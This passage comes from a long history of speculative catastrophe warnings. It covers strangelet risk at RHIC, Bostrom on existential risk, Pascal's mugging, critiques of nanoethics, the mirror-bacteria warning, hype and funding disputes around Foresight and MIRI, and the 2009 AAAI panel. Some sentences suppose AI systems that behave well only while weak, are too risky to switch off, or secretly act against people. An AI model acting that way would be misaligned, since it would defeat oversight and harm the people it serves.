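Three physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, based their argument on stars instead. A strangelet made in space would end up in a new star and blow it up, and astronomers see too few such explosions for this to happen often. The physicists put the limit at 2 × 10⁻⁸. But a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest near a detector and still decay long before a star could form around it. The two teams had found weaknesses in each other's evidence, and Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", so their case depended on theory.

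Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the public a simpler version in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), released on 6 October, two days after the laboratory had celebrated RHIC's commissioning. In it, Marburger said that nature had been creating comparable collisions for billions of years.

### How small is small enough?

In September 2000, Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, listed further ways in which the evidence from the Moon and stars could fail, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000). He did not challenge the theoretical case. He also asked how small the chance of destroying the Earth had to be before anyone should run the experiment, which nobody at Brookhaven had answered.

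The committee's first version had said that its weaker limits, one of which was about one in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) later suggested, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, how four able physicists could have written this. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. This rules out only near-certain disaster, although the figure sounds more reassuring than that. If RHIC had one chance in 10,000 of destroying the Earth, the Moon should have met about one dangerous strangelet, and its survival would be unsurprising, with a probability of e⁻¹, or 37 per cent.

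Kent proposed measuring such a risk by the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About six billion people were alive in 1999, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 6,000 expected deaths. The CERN physicists' limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which they had called safe and stringent, amounts to 120 expected deaths, and the revised lunar limit of one in 100,000 amounts to 60,000. Kent pointed out that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

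Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd". But it is ordinary practice in risk analysis, and he would have needed a reason to exempt the largest possible accident. Kent stressed that the figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper limit and is not a forecast. The true number is zero if the accepted theory is right.

The hard part is deciding how far to trust the theory. A calculated chance of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ means little if there is even one chance in a billion that the calculation has left something out. Good physicists sometimes leave things out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

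For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an experiment if it is less likely to end the world than an asteroid is. The chance of an asteroid doing so is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that a factory's operators could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that everybody dies eventually.

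An earlier threshold for acceptable risk had even less justification. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up.

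Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set such limits in advance. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero suggested a "red team" to argue that the experiment was dangerous. The American judge Richard Posner went further in 2004 and proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research, including research on nanotechnology. Kapusta thought Brookhaven's committee had been fair, since physicists love to find fault with each other's calculations. The CERN team had indeed found a fault in the lunar argument. But Kent says that Brookhaven did not seek new approval after the committee revised its report, and that in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version. Yudkowsky, who was not worried about accelerators, called the review "a work of public relations" because everyone had known what answer it was supposed to give.

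### Bostrom on trial and error

RHIC ran for about a quarter of a century without destroying the Earth. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a general argument on this difficulty in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which he defined as risks that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

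Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about human extinction. He argued that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, which is how they made boilers, aeroplanes and most other technologies safe, because nobody would survive the first disaster to learn from it. They would have to foresee such dangers and act beforehand, perhaps at considerable cost. He did not expect markets or single countries to do enough, because everyone in the world benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not they have helped to pay for it. Future generations, who would benefit most, cannot pay at all.

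Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first on his list of sudden disasters. The list also included a badly programmed superintelligence and, further down, accidental grey goo and physics experiments.

Bostrom's argument is sound for a danger that arrives complete and without warning, as a strangelet would. With most dangers, people can learn more from tests or smaller failures. An engineer can test parts of a machine separately, and a germ may escape from a laboratory and infect three people before another one infects millions. Kent similarly suggested that RHIC could have begun with cautious experiments to check the theory. So Bostrom's conclusion depends on whether small failures would resemble the large one closely enough for people to learn how to prevent it. They might not if a machine behaved well only while it was weak.

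### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is that it can justify anything. Kent's figures illustrate the objection, though he was arguing in favor of such reasoning. He supposed that ten billion people might live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, for a total of 10¹⁷ future lives. If those lives count as much as present ones, a one in 10¹⁷ chance of ending them all is as bad as one certain death. Kent therefore lowered his limit on the acceptable risk from an experiment to 10⁻²² a year.

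Nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ from one of 10⁻²² when both are guesses, so whoever chooses the number decides whether the risk seems to deserve attention. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in 2007, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh the doubt.

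The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy. Kent conceded that an experiment might have a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saved a vast number of future lives, and that this chance might not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone who counts every remote harm has to count every remote benefit too, and the total then depends on which ones they happen to think of.

This objection is strong against acting on numbers that have no evidence behind them, but much weaker against people who think the danger is likely. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. A one-in-four chance is worth attention even without counting trillions of future people. But he called the figure a subjective opinion, and a critic could fairly ask where it came from.

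### The precautionary principle

Some people hoped to avoid these guesses by following the precautionary principle. In Johnson's wording, it makes sense to take precautions against a plausible threat even before anyone has fully shown that an activity causes the harm. The principle would have helped the ETC Group's campaign for a moratorium on nanomaterials.

The main difficulty is that precautions can do harm too. A ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Max More had used this argument against Joy, counting the patients whom banned medicines would have saved. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the general principle incoherent because a rule against taking risks forbids both acting and not acting.

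Sunstein nevertheless thought the precautionary principle sensible for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. The exception is reasonable because people can correct most mistakes later, but not these. It would cover a runaway replicator only if the threat is plausible, and Drexler and Smalley had disagreed about whether it was. Some versions of the principle count only credible threats, which can make them less cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the possible loss is very large.

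### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the debate had started at the wrong point. By 2007 governments were paying for research on the ethics of nanotechnology, and much of it dealt with immortality, mind-reading machines and brain enhancement. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, said that no scientific field had ever faced "such intense scrutiny so prematurely".

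Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described how a sentence can turn a remote possibility into an urgent problem. A writer might begin by saying that if molecular manufacturing arrives within fifty years, goods will become abundant, and then conclude that we must prepare now for an economy without scarcity. The first claim is about something that may never happen, but the second treats it as on its way. Nordmann called this move foreshortening the conditional.

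His most serious complaint was that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devoted it to "incredible futures" had less for things that were already happening. Doctors were treating tremors and depression with electrodes in patients' brains, which could change a person's mood at the flick of a switch. He thought this deserved more attention than the prospect of reading thoughts. He also complained that enthusiasts confused what physics allows with what engineers can build. In an earlier talk, reported in *Against nanoethics*, a post on Richard Jones's blog, he said that as a citizen he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that did not break a law of nature.

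Nordmann objected to only some kinds of thinking about the future. He accepted warnings about global warming because people had first become convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. They did not assume any scientific breakthrough.

Nordmann was right that speculative warnings can move quickly from a possibility to a demand for action. Joy went from the possibility of assemblers to a worldwide system of inspection in a few pages. But attention to one worry may not reduce attention to another. Nordmann offered no measurements, and the researchers who later ran experiments on the question studied warnings about AI.

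Some of Nordmann's other examples now look weaker too. He mocked a forecast that paralysed patients might communicate through a brain implant at the speed of speech by 2020. The forecasters had extrapolated from a rise in speed from two bits a minute in 2002 to forty in 2006. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic by some years, but it was more accurate than Nordmann's dismissal of it. He was correct that nobody was reading thoughts, since the implants decoded a patient's attempts to move the mouth and throat.

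Nordmann was hardest on a 2006 essay by Bostrom, who had written that anyone who assumed there would be no human-level AI by 2050 was "making a big assumption", and that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to creationists who say that biologists without absolute proof of evolution should accept creationism as one more unproven theory. The comparison was unfair because Bostrom had asked people only to allow for the machines, not to believe in them, and allowing for two outcomes is normal when nobody knows which will happen. Intelligent machines needed early thought more than any other future that Nordmann called incredible.

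### Two replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008, calling speculation a red herring. She accepted that people have limited time for ethical questions, but argued that they should spend it where it does the most good rather than on whatever is current or most likely. An unlikely disaster can deserve more preparation than a likely nuisance if it is bad enough, which is why people insure their houses. She added that if ethicists had to wait until a technology was close, scientists would get no guidance during the years when they could most easily change direction.

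Roache's answer is better than Nordmann's as a principle but harder to apply. Deciding where attention does the most good requires some idea of how likely each outcome is, and Nordmann's complaint was that nobody had one. Roache's rule works well for house fires and fairly well for asteroids. For a technology that may be impossible, it depends on the same guesses about probability that made Pascal's mugging a problem.

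Armin Grunwald, who ran a German institute for technology assessment, took a position between them. He agreed that much of this work was too speculative to guide decisions, but he didn't want philosophers to stop. He proposed calling it "explorative philosophy", which would clarify ideas and examine how much knowledge supported each picture of the future. Advice about what to allow or forbid could come later, when there was something definite to advise on.

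This proposal would have suited the dispute over assemblers. An explorative study in 1990 could have listed the conditions necessary for grey goo and which of those conditions anyone could test, without recommending a treaty. The proposal helps less when the early years are the only time to act, because an adviser who waits for firm knowledge may get it too late.

Ethicists of technology still disagree about whether speculative risks deserve attention. In 2023, *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* defended speculation by people who know the science and say openly that they are speculating. In 2025, *From Nano to Quantum* applied Nordmann's call for a "reality check" to quantum technology, and *Ethics Readiness of Technology* argued that the method of ethical assessment should match the maturity of the invention.

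### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of biologists asked the world not to create mirror organisms, which nobody yet knew how to make. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), had 38 authors, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, as well as Craig Venter, whose institute had made the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome.

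Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. It would work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but other organisms would have trouble recognising or digesting it.

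Immune systems detect germs partly by the shape of their molecules and cut up their proteins with enzymes that fit only the usual form. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in a person, an animal or a plant without triggering much of an immune response. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria would get little nourishment from it. The authors feared that it could spread through soil and water and kill on a very large scale.

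The best reason for doubt is that most sugars and amino acids in nature would be the wrong way round for a mirror bacterium to use as food. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary bacteria can live on these alone. A mirror organism that used sunlight would need little more than carbon dioxide, water and minerals. It is uncertain whether a mirror organism could grow fast enough to compete in the wild, and nobody can fully test this without making one.

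The scenario closely resembles the one in *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler imagined tough artificial bacteria with no natural enemies. The mirror-life paper reached a firmer conclusion than he had: "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created", according to *The story of mirror life* (2025). On how long it would take to create them, Szostak said, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?", and the 2025 account reports estimates of between 10 and 50 years.

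Other scientists and officials took the matter up quickly. Biologists discussed it at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the meeting there on recombinant DNA, and researchers held further conferences on it in Paris and Manchester that year. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Few people argued for building a mirror bacterium, but there was disagreement about how far short of one research should stop. A mirror ribosome, for instance, would be a cheap way to make mirror proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Nobody had made a mirror cell by December 2026.

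### Why biologists listened

Most of the steps in the argument behind the warning involve things that already exist, although Nordmann could still have objected that it begins with an "if" and requires breakthroughs. Bacteria copy themselves and live in the open, which chemists doubted any assembler could do. Researchers can make a mirror protein today and see how immune cells respond to it. To discuss the danger, a biologist only has to imagine a familiar organism with its molecules reversed, while Drexler's critics had to imagine the whole machine.

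The people giving the warning were also the people most able to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the paper's first author, had been working towards one but gave it up after studying the risks. It would have been difficult to dismiss her as an outsider who didn't understand the chemistry. She and her co-authors also published a long technical report on how mirror bacteria might be made and what harm they could do, so sceptics had specific claims to check.

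The biologists were also asking for a small sacrifice. Mirror molecules have promising uses, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell, and hardly anyone's career depended on building one. Smalley, by contrast, had a national research programme to protect. The biologists asked people to give up one kind of organism, which is much closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's call to give up large parts of three fields.

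It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered. People accept a warning more easily when heeding it requires little sacrifice, whether or not it is true. The 38 authors had also chosen to sign, so their agreement does not measure opinion among biologists in general. But their reputations would probably not have been enough to get the warning accepted if the mechanism had been as doubtful as Drexler's seemed to chemists. Drexler had not been persuaded that assemblers were impossible, despite Smalley's Nobel Prize.

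## Why the warners were accused of hype, and what the evidence shows

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were giving up research of their own, so it was hard to say they had something to gain. Critics did accuse Drexler, Warwick and Joy of this, usually with the word "hype", which covered several accusations. One was that warning about a technology advertises it, because only something very powerful could end the world. Another was that fear brings in donations. Some critics thought the warners enjoyed the attention. Drexler's supporters in turn accused the scientists who denied the danger of protecting their grants.

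These charges need different evidence. For example, a tax return can show whether an institute grew rich, but not whether its founder liked being on television.

### Warnings as advertising

Drexler complained as early as 1990 that reporters mistook him for a salesman. But his critics, including Peter Atkins and David Jones in their 1995 reviews, objected to his promises rather than his warnings. Technology Review reported in 1999 that many researchers ignored Drexler's ideas as "an unwanted distraction", but none of the scientists it quoted suggested that he had exaggerated the dangers to make his machines sound impressive. Virginia Postrel wrote in 2000 that a "hype machine" was running again, but she meant the publicity used to sell *Wired* magazine. Richard Jones came closer to accusing the warners of hype in 2011, when he called it curious that the keenest believers also spread the worst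 fears.

Drexler did, however, use the danger as an argument for the technology. Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wrote in *Nanotechnology*, a letter to the Foresight Institute's supporters, that the attacks had "confirmed and strengthened" the institute's concern about abuse (Drexler, 2001). He concluded that development should go faster, because a secret project would need less money and be easier to hide as laboratories and equipment improved around the world. "Let's do it fast," he wrote, while the work was still difficult and expensive.

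A person who thinks the machines are inevitable can believe this sincerely, and Drexler had argued along the same lines since 1986. But he also told readers of his letter that it would take "years, even decades" to work out how to prevent abuse and turn the methods into official policy. He did not discuss the objection that, if the defences need decades, building the weapons sooner leaves less time to prepare them.

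The Singularity Institute also wanted to build what it warned about. When the institute began accepting donations in April 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity. But neither institute had a product to sell. The charge of hype fits the company Zyvex better, since it hoped to build assemblers. Yet its employee Robert Freitas called for a moratorium on replicators that could forage for themselves, which is hard to explain as advertising.

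### Warnings as fundraising

Before 2000, critics rarely said in print that the warners were after money. The clearest example is the Glasgow *Herald*'s description of Warwick as "out there on the funding stump", which *Salon* repeated in 1999, but the remark was about the chip in his arm rather than his warnings.

The bluntest accusation about nanotechnology is in *Cargo Cult Science*, an undated post on the consultant Tim Harper's website. It must date from 2003 or later, because it calls Ralph Merkle a professor and he became one at Georgia Tech that year. The post describes a business meeting in Spain that stopped when academics berated a speaker for showing a picture of a desktop nanofactory. Over dinner, some well-known nanoscientists compared the Foresight Institute to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens created humanity. In this comparison, Drexler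 was the prophet, *Nanosystems* was the holy book, and the institute's regular donors, called Senior Associates, were promised eternal life "in return for stocking the cults coffers".

Harper had his own financial interest, since he made his living advising on nanotechnology that companies could already use. His post also attributed the donations to the hope of living for ever, and it did not mention grey goo or weapons.

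Drexler's own letter of December 2001 is better evidence, and it shows that Foresight did use fear to raise money that winter. After describing the threat from terrorists, he asked readers to use "our brains and our wallets" and said the most urgent need was for cash or stock. He ended with the hope that nanotechnology would never have "its own Sept. 11". An anonymous supporter had offered to match donations up to $35,000, and a second donor raised the limit to $50,000. Foresight later reported that its members had given enough to earn the full match.

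Foresight's other appeals were different. Late April 2000, six weeks after Joy's essay went on sale, would have been an especially good time to raise money from people who were afraid of replicators. In *"Engines of Creation 2000" needs your help* (2000), the Foresight Institute asked for up to $145,000 to update Drexler's book. Christine Peterson listed eight questions that the project would try to influence, including whether anybody could prevent nanotechnological warfare, who would own the resources of outer space, and whether governments would panic about encrypted private currencies. She assured members that trying to improve the future was "great fun", and mentioned neither Joy nor grey goo.

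The Foresight Institute had used the same cheerful tone in the 1980s. In its *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), Peterson asked for volunteers to freeze tissue from endangered species so that nanotechnology could one day restore them. She suggested dragging a rake through the rainforest canopy from a helicopter to collect leaves. One benefit she listed was that the project would "make clear the lifesaving potential of nanotechnology". This was promotion, but the danger she cited, the loss of rainforests, was already happening.

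### The institutes' finances

The warnings were a poor way to make money, if that was their purpose. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004* records annual fundraising drives going back to 1998, in which a wealthy supporter usually offered between $35,000 and $50,000 if other members matched it. The drive that ended in January 2001 raised $35,000 from members and another $35,000 in matching funds. The federal government spent $465 million on nanotechnology that year, about 6,600 times as much. The drives are only a rough guide to the institute's income because they leave out ordinary memberships and conference fees, but even ten times that drive's total would have been tiny compared with federal spending.

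The digitised tax figures in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* begin in 2010, when the institute's total revenue was $136,880. Peterson, who helped found it in 1986, received $10,000 from it in 2013 and $15,000 in 2014. James Bennett, who sat on its board with her and Drexler in 1988, was still a director in 2024, and no filing since 2013 records any pay for him.

Foresight has become much richer since the quarrel over grey goo, but that money is a poor explanation for a warning published in 1986. Its revenue reached $1.6 million in 2021 and $9.36 million in 2024, about twenty years after the quarrel, and neither Drexler nor Peterson was among the officers listed for 2024. Foresight paid its chief executive $276,150 that year, and a critic could reasonably ask what its present staff gain from talking about future technologies.

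The early Singularity Institute was poorer still. In November 2002 Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had founded it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told supporters they could no longer fund it because of personal money problems. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he had been receiving $24,000 a year and free housing on their property. He thought $32,000 a year, about half what a typical American programmer earned, would replace both. One earlier donor had paid for another four months. After that he would live on his savings, and if they ran low he would look for a job that left him some energy for the work, an outcome he would "consider a failure".

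He did not expect much from the large charitable foundations, partly because their committees were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". As both a director and the fellowship's recipient, he also promised to be paid only from donations earmarked for the fellowship, which the law did not require.

The order of events also counts against the fundraising charge. The Atkinses began donating in 2000, when Yudkowsky wanted to bring about a superintelligence as fast as possible and assumed it would be good. His first donors were therefore funding the promise of a good superintelligence, and he was living on their money when he published his long warning about unfriendly machines the following year. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings continued to list its official purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial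 Intelligence" until 2006.

The Singularity Institute raised more money later. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a drive that matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006, and in 2007 he and two other donors gave $323,000 between them. The institute's filing for 2009 put Yudkowsky's pay at $95,000, though he said this mistakenly included an extra month. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten donors who have each given at least $500,000, among them the Thiel Foundation and several people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency. By then, warning about AI could support a career, but the institute's revenue did not always cover its expenses. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives revenue of $1.53 million and expenses of $6.51 million for 2024.

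Joy had no institute and didn't need one, because he was already rich from Sun Microsystems. In January 2005 he joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. McMullen (2005), in *Silicon Valley Saga*, passed the news to a mailing list under a headline about a guru who "Flips To the Money Side". The headline was fair, because thirteen months earlier Joy had complained to *Wired* that investors in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not have to pay if something went wrong. But the essay had not obviously helped him get the job, and someone planning to invest in new technologies would have gained very little from a worldwide agreement to give some of them up.

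Joy's new job is a reason for some suspicion of what he said afterwards. In 2006 his firm set up a $200 million fund for companies working on defences against pandemics and biological attacks, and such companies do better when people are afraid of plagues. But Joy had already spent six years saying, without being paid to, that he was afraid of them himself.

### Fame

Kevin Warwick is the warner most easily shown to have sought publicity, because he admitted that he liked publicity. Postrel called Joy a "techno-celebrity" in 2000, and the chemistry student James Nowick had made a similar complaint about Drexler in 1990.

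Seeking publicity does not show that the warners were insincere, because people who sincerely believe in a danger also need attention if anyone is to act on their warning. Joy appeared on every television programme that asked him in March 2000, which fits either explanation. The occasions when the warners turned down attention are better evidence. Joy wrote two books to follow his most famous magazine article and published neither. *Technology Review* repeatedly asked Drexler for an interview for its 1999 profile, and he refused, though by then he had reason to expect an unflattering article. Ed Regis reported that Drexler had kept his idea to himself for three or four years because it frightened him. These choices suggest that neither man cared mainly about fame. There is no similar example for Warwick, but that does not weaken his argument about machines that would be too risky to switch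 off.

### Grants on the other side

Drexler's supporters thought his opponents were the ones with money at stake. Hughes made the charge most directly, soon after the nanotechnology Act of December 2003. He wrote that the critics at the NNI "hold the purse strings", and that officials tried to avoid a public outcry, partly by discrediting Drexler. This is plausible, because the Act authorised $3.7 billion over four years, and a chemist had far more to lose from a frightened Congress than Drexler could have hoped to get from his members. But Richard Smalley, whom Hughes accused the NNI of using to discredit Drexler, had told *Technology Review* the core of his objection early in 1999, before Clinton announced the NNI. He published it in full only in September 2001, when there was a programme to protect.

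Drexler liked to present himself as outside this competition. He joked at Foresight's conference in November 1998 that he had never been refused a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any". If that was literally true, he had taken no grant money from the chemists who resented him. But he still cared how the government spent its money. In a later statement on the website Edge, he complained that interest in more fashionable topics had "diverted resources" from the technologies that mattered most in the long run. He wrote that molecular machine systems "must be a central priority" of the NNI, and that policy makers did not need to defer to "narrow technical experts". So he and the chemists both wanted a say in spending the same money, which the chemists were already receiving.

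Hughes also recorded an extreme example of this kind of reasoning. During lunch at the debate he attended, he overheard someone say that the military must already have a secret programme to build assemblers, and that the public argument was disinformation meant to mislead everyone else. Hughes found this credible and asked Drexler, who replied, "Those things are hard to know about." Under this theory, an official's dismissal of assemblers is evidence that they work, and an official's praise presumably would be as well.

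### Muehlhauser's case study

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser examined why molecular nanotechnology, the field that Drexler started, had grown so slowly. He compared it with cryonics and found similar mistakes in both fields.

Advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics had written for the general public before they had done much technical work. The press coverage annoyed chemists and cryobiologists, who saw ideas with little scientific support getting more attention than their own research. Some also suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money. Muehlhauser says they were wrong about the money, and the Foresight Institute's financial accounts support him. The advocates then made matters worse by being rude about the sciences whose help they most needed. Finally, the established scientists worked to keep them out.

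The parts about publicity and rudeness fit Drexler fairly well. He had published a scientific paper in 1981, and in the spring of 1988 he taught a ten-week, mostly highly technical course at Stanford to about fifty students. But his technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out six years after *Engines of Creation*, and by then most chemists who had heard of him knew him from the earlier, popular book. His 1998 speech, in which he told a room full of researchers that "there is no controversy", is a clear example of disparagement.

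The evidence that chemists excluded Drexler is weaker. Muehlhauser's examples all concern cryonics and come from a history written by a cryonicist. According to that history, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and asked California's funeral regulators to shut the cryonicists down. Chemists did nothing so organised to Drexler. Several of the best-known chemists came to his conferences, and Smalley gave the keynote at one.

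Muehlhauser stressed that he was "very uncertain" whether any of this had made a difference. Both fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. The people who warned about mirror bacteria avoided all of these mistakes, but their science was also easier to believe, so their example doesn't settle the question.

Muehlhauser had reasons to be biased. He had run MIRI from 2011 to 2015, and his new employer, Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk, which Open Philanthropy was funding. Any such bias should have made him kinder to outsiders with alarming ideas, so the fact that he put a good part of the blame on them is a reason to take him seriously.

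### Boundary work

Muehlhauser, like McCray, calls this kind of exclusion boundary work. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 and observed that scientists usually draw such lines when money or authority depends on them. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the line in different places depending on the rival. Tyndall called science practical and useful when he compared it with religion and a pure search for knowledge when he compared it with engineering, and he could defend each statement.

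Patrick McCray found that the promoters of the NNI also used Drexler's ideas in their early speeches and brochures, though they later treated him as an outsider. Others kept only the frightening part of those ideas. In January 2004 the Foresight Institute (2004) objected to a report on nanotechnology for the state of California. Peterson complained that the original goal of building with molecular machines was "entirely absent", and that such machines appeared only as the plague of robots in Michael Crichton's *Prey*.

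In *The Visioneers* (2013), McCray calls Drexler and his mentor Gerard O'Neill "visioneers", meaning people who imagine a very different future, do engineering studies to show that it is possible, and then promote it. By this definition, promotion was part of their work from the beginning, so the fact that they promoted their ideas doesn't show that their engineering was insincere.

Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin examined the letters between Drexler and Smalley in *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011). They argue that both men were trying to decide what would count as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. They also point to the magazine that printed the letters, *Chemical & Engineering News*. It is neither a research journal nor a newspaper, and publications of this kind gain readers by turning complicated doubts into a fight between two people. This helps explain why the exchange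 contained so little chemistry, and it means that editors also had something to gain.

Arie Rip, a Dutch sociologist of science, offered a kinder explanation of why nanoscientists were so quick to deny the danger. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he described beliefs that they shared with one another and seldom checked. One was that public enthusiasm for a new technology naturally turns to disgust, as it had with genetically modified crops. Rip called their fear that other people would be afraid "nanophobia-phobia". Opinion polls support him, since they found much less public fear than the scientists expected. A chemist could therefore have denied the danger of replicators because he misjudged the public, rather than to protect his own grant.

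### How much a motive proves

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a proposed machine is dangerous, and the head of an institute that depends on donations then warns that it is. The listener guesses that this person would give a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings bring in money either way. On those figures, the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how a financial motive can weaken a warning as evidence.

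In 1,000 such cases the danger would be real in 100, and 90 of those would produce a warning. It would be unreal in 900, and 540 of those would produce a warning too. Of the 630 warnings, 90 would be true, so the listener's estimate should rise to

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 per cent. If the same warning came from someone with no interest in the matter, who would give a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise to 50 per cent. The motive has made the warning much less informative.

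The accusation of hype does not make the warning evidence of safety. Even if a critic proved that the head of the institute would say the same thing whatever the facts were, the listener's estimate of the danger would stay at 10 per cent. A warning could lower that estimate only if the person were less likely to give it when the danger was real than when it was not, and nobody has accused Drexler or Yudkowsky of that. Silence from someone with so much to gain from a warning would be stronger evidence, and should lower the estimate to less than 3 per cent.

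Additional warnings strengthen the evidence for a risk only if the people giving them reached their conclusions independently. Joy took much of what he wrote about grey goo from Drexler, so a reader who had already taken *Engines of Creation* into account should not have counted that part of Joy's essay as an independent warning.

This arithmetic applies to claims taken on someone's word, not to arguments that others can check. Hal Finney suspected that Freitas's paper on replicators had a political purpose, but his useful contribution was to find the energy figure on which the 20-month estimate depended, and he could have found it even if he had trusted Freitas completely.

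The same reasoning applies to people who deny a danger. Suppose a chemist with a federal grant would call the machine harmless 90 per cent of the time if it were harmless, and 60 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. A listener who hears only the chemist's denial should lower the estimated chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 7. If the chemist and the head of the institute both speak, and neither has influenced the other, the two adjustments cancel exactly and the estimate returns to 10 per cent.

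## 2005 to 2026: how the reception of AI warnings changed

When the Singularity Institute was surviving from one donation to the next, Eliezer Yudkowsky could not plausibly be accused of warning about AI to protect a business. Over the next twenty years, AI researchers who had once dismissed the danger began to sign statements about it. By the end of that period, many of the most prominent people warning about AI ran the companies building it, and so were open to that accusation.

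### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society, set up a panel of leading researchers to look into the warnings. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng, who later became the best-known sceptic of such warnings. The panel split into three groups, on long-term concerns, nearer-term problems, and law and ethics. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975.

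*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel's long-term group wanted to tell outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were, and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". The report doesn't give that rationale. The closest it comes is a remark that AI researchers themselves found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a reason to expect the danger later, but it isn't evidence that the danger would be less severe.

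Horvitz and Selman attributed the worry to lay people, novelists and futurists. This placed it outside their field, as chemists had done with Drexler's ideas, but it was not quite accurate, because the mathematicians Turing and Good had also raised it.

The second group was more willing to think ahead. It imagined malicious software that would study its victims for a long time and then secretly act against them. Its members knew of no such case, but they recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence". The long-term group recommended something similar in milder terms. It wanted better ways to check what complex programs might do, and some members wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion. The panel was therefore willing to study speculative risks but objected to alarming people about them.

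Horvitz (2014) traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running programme of reports on AI and society, back to the panel.

### Programs that could see

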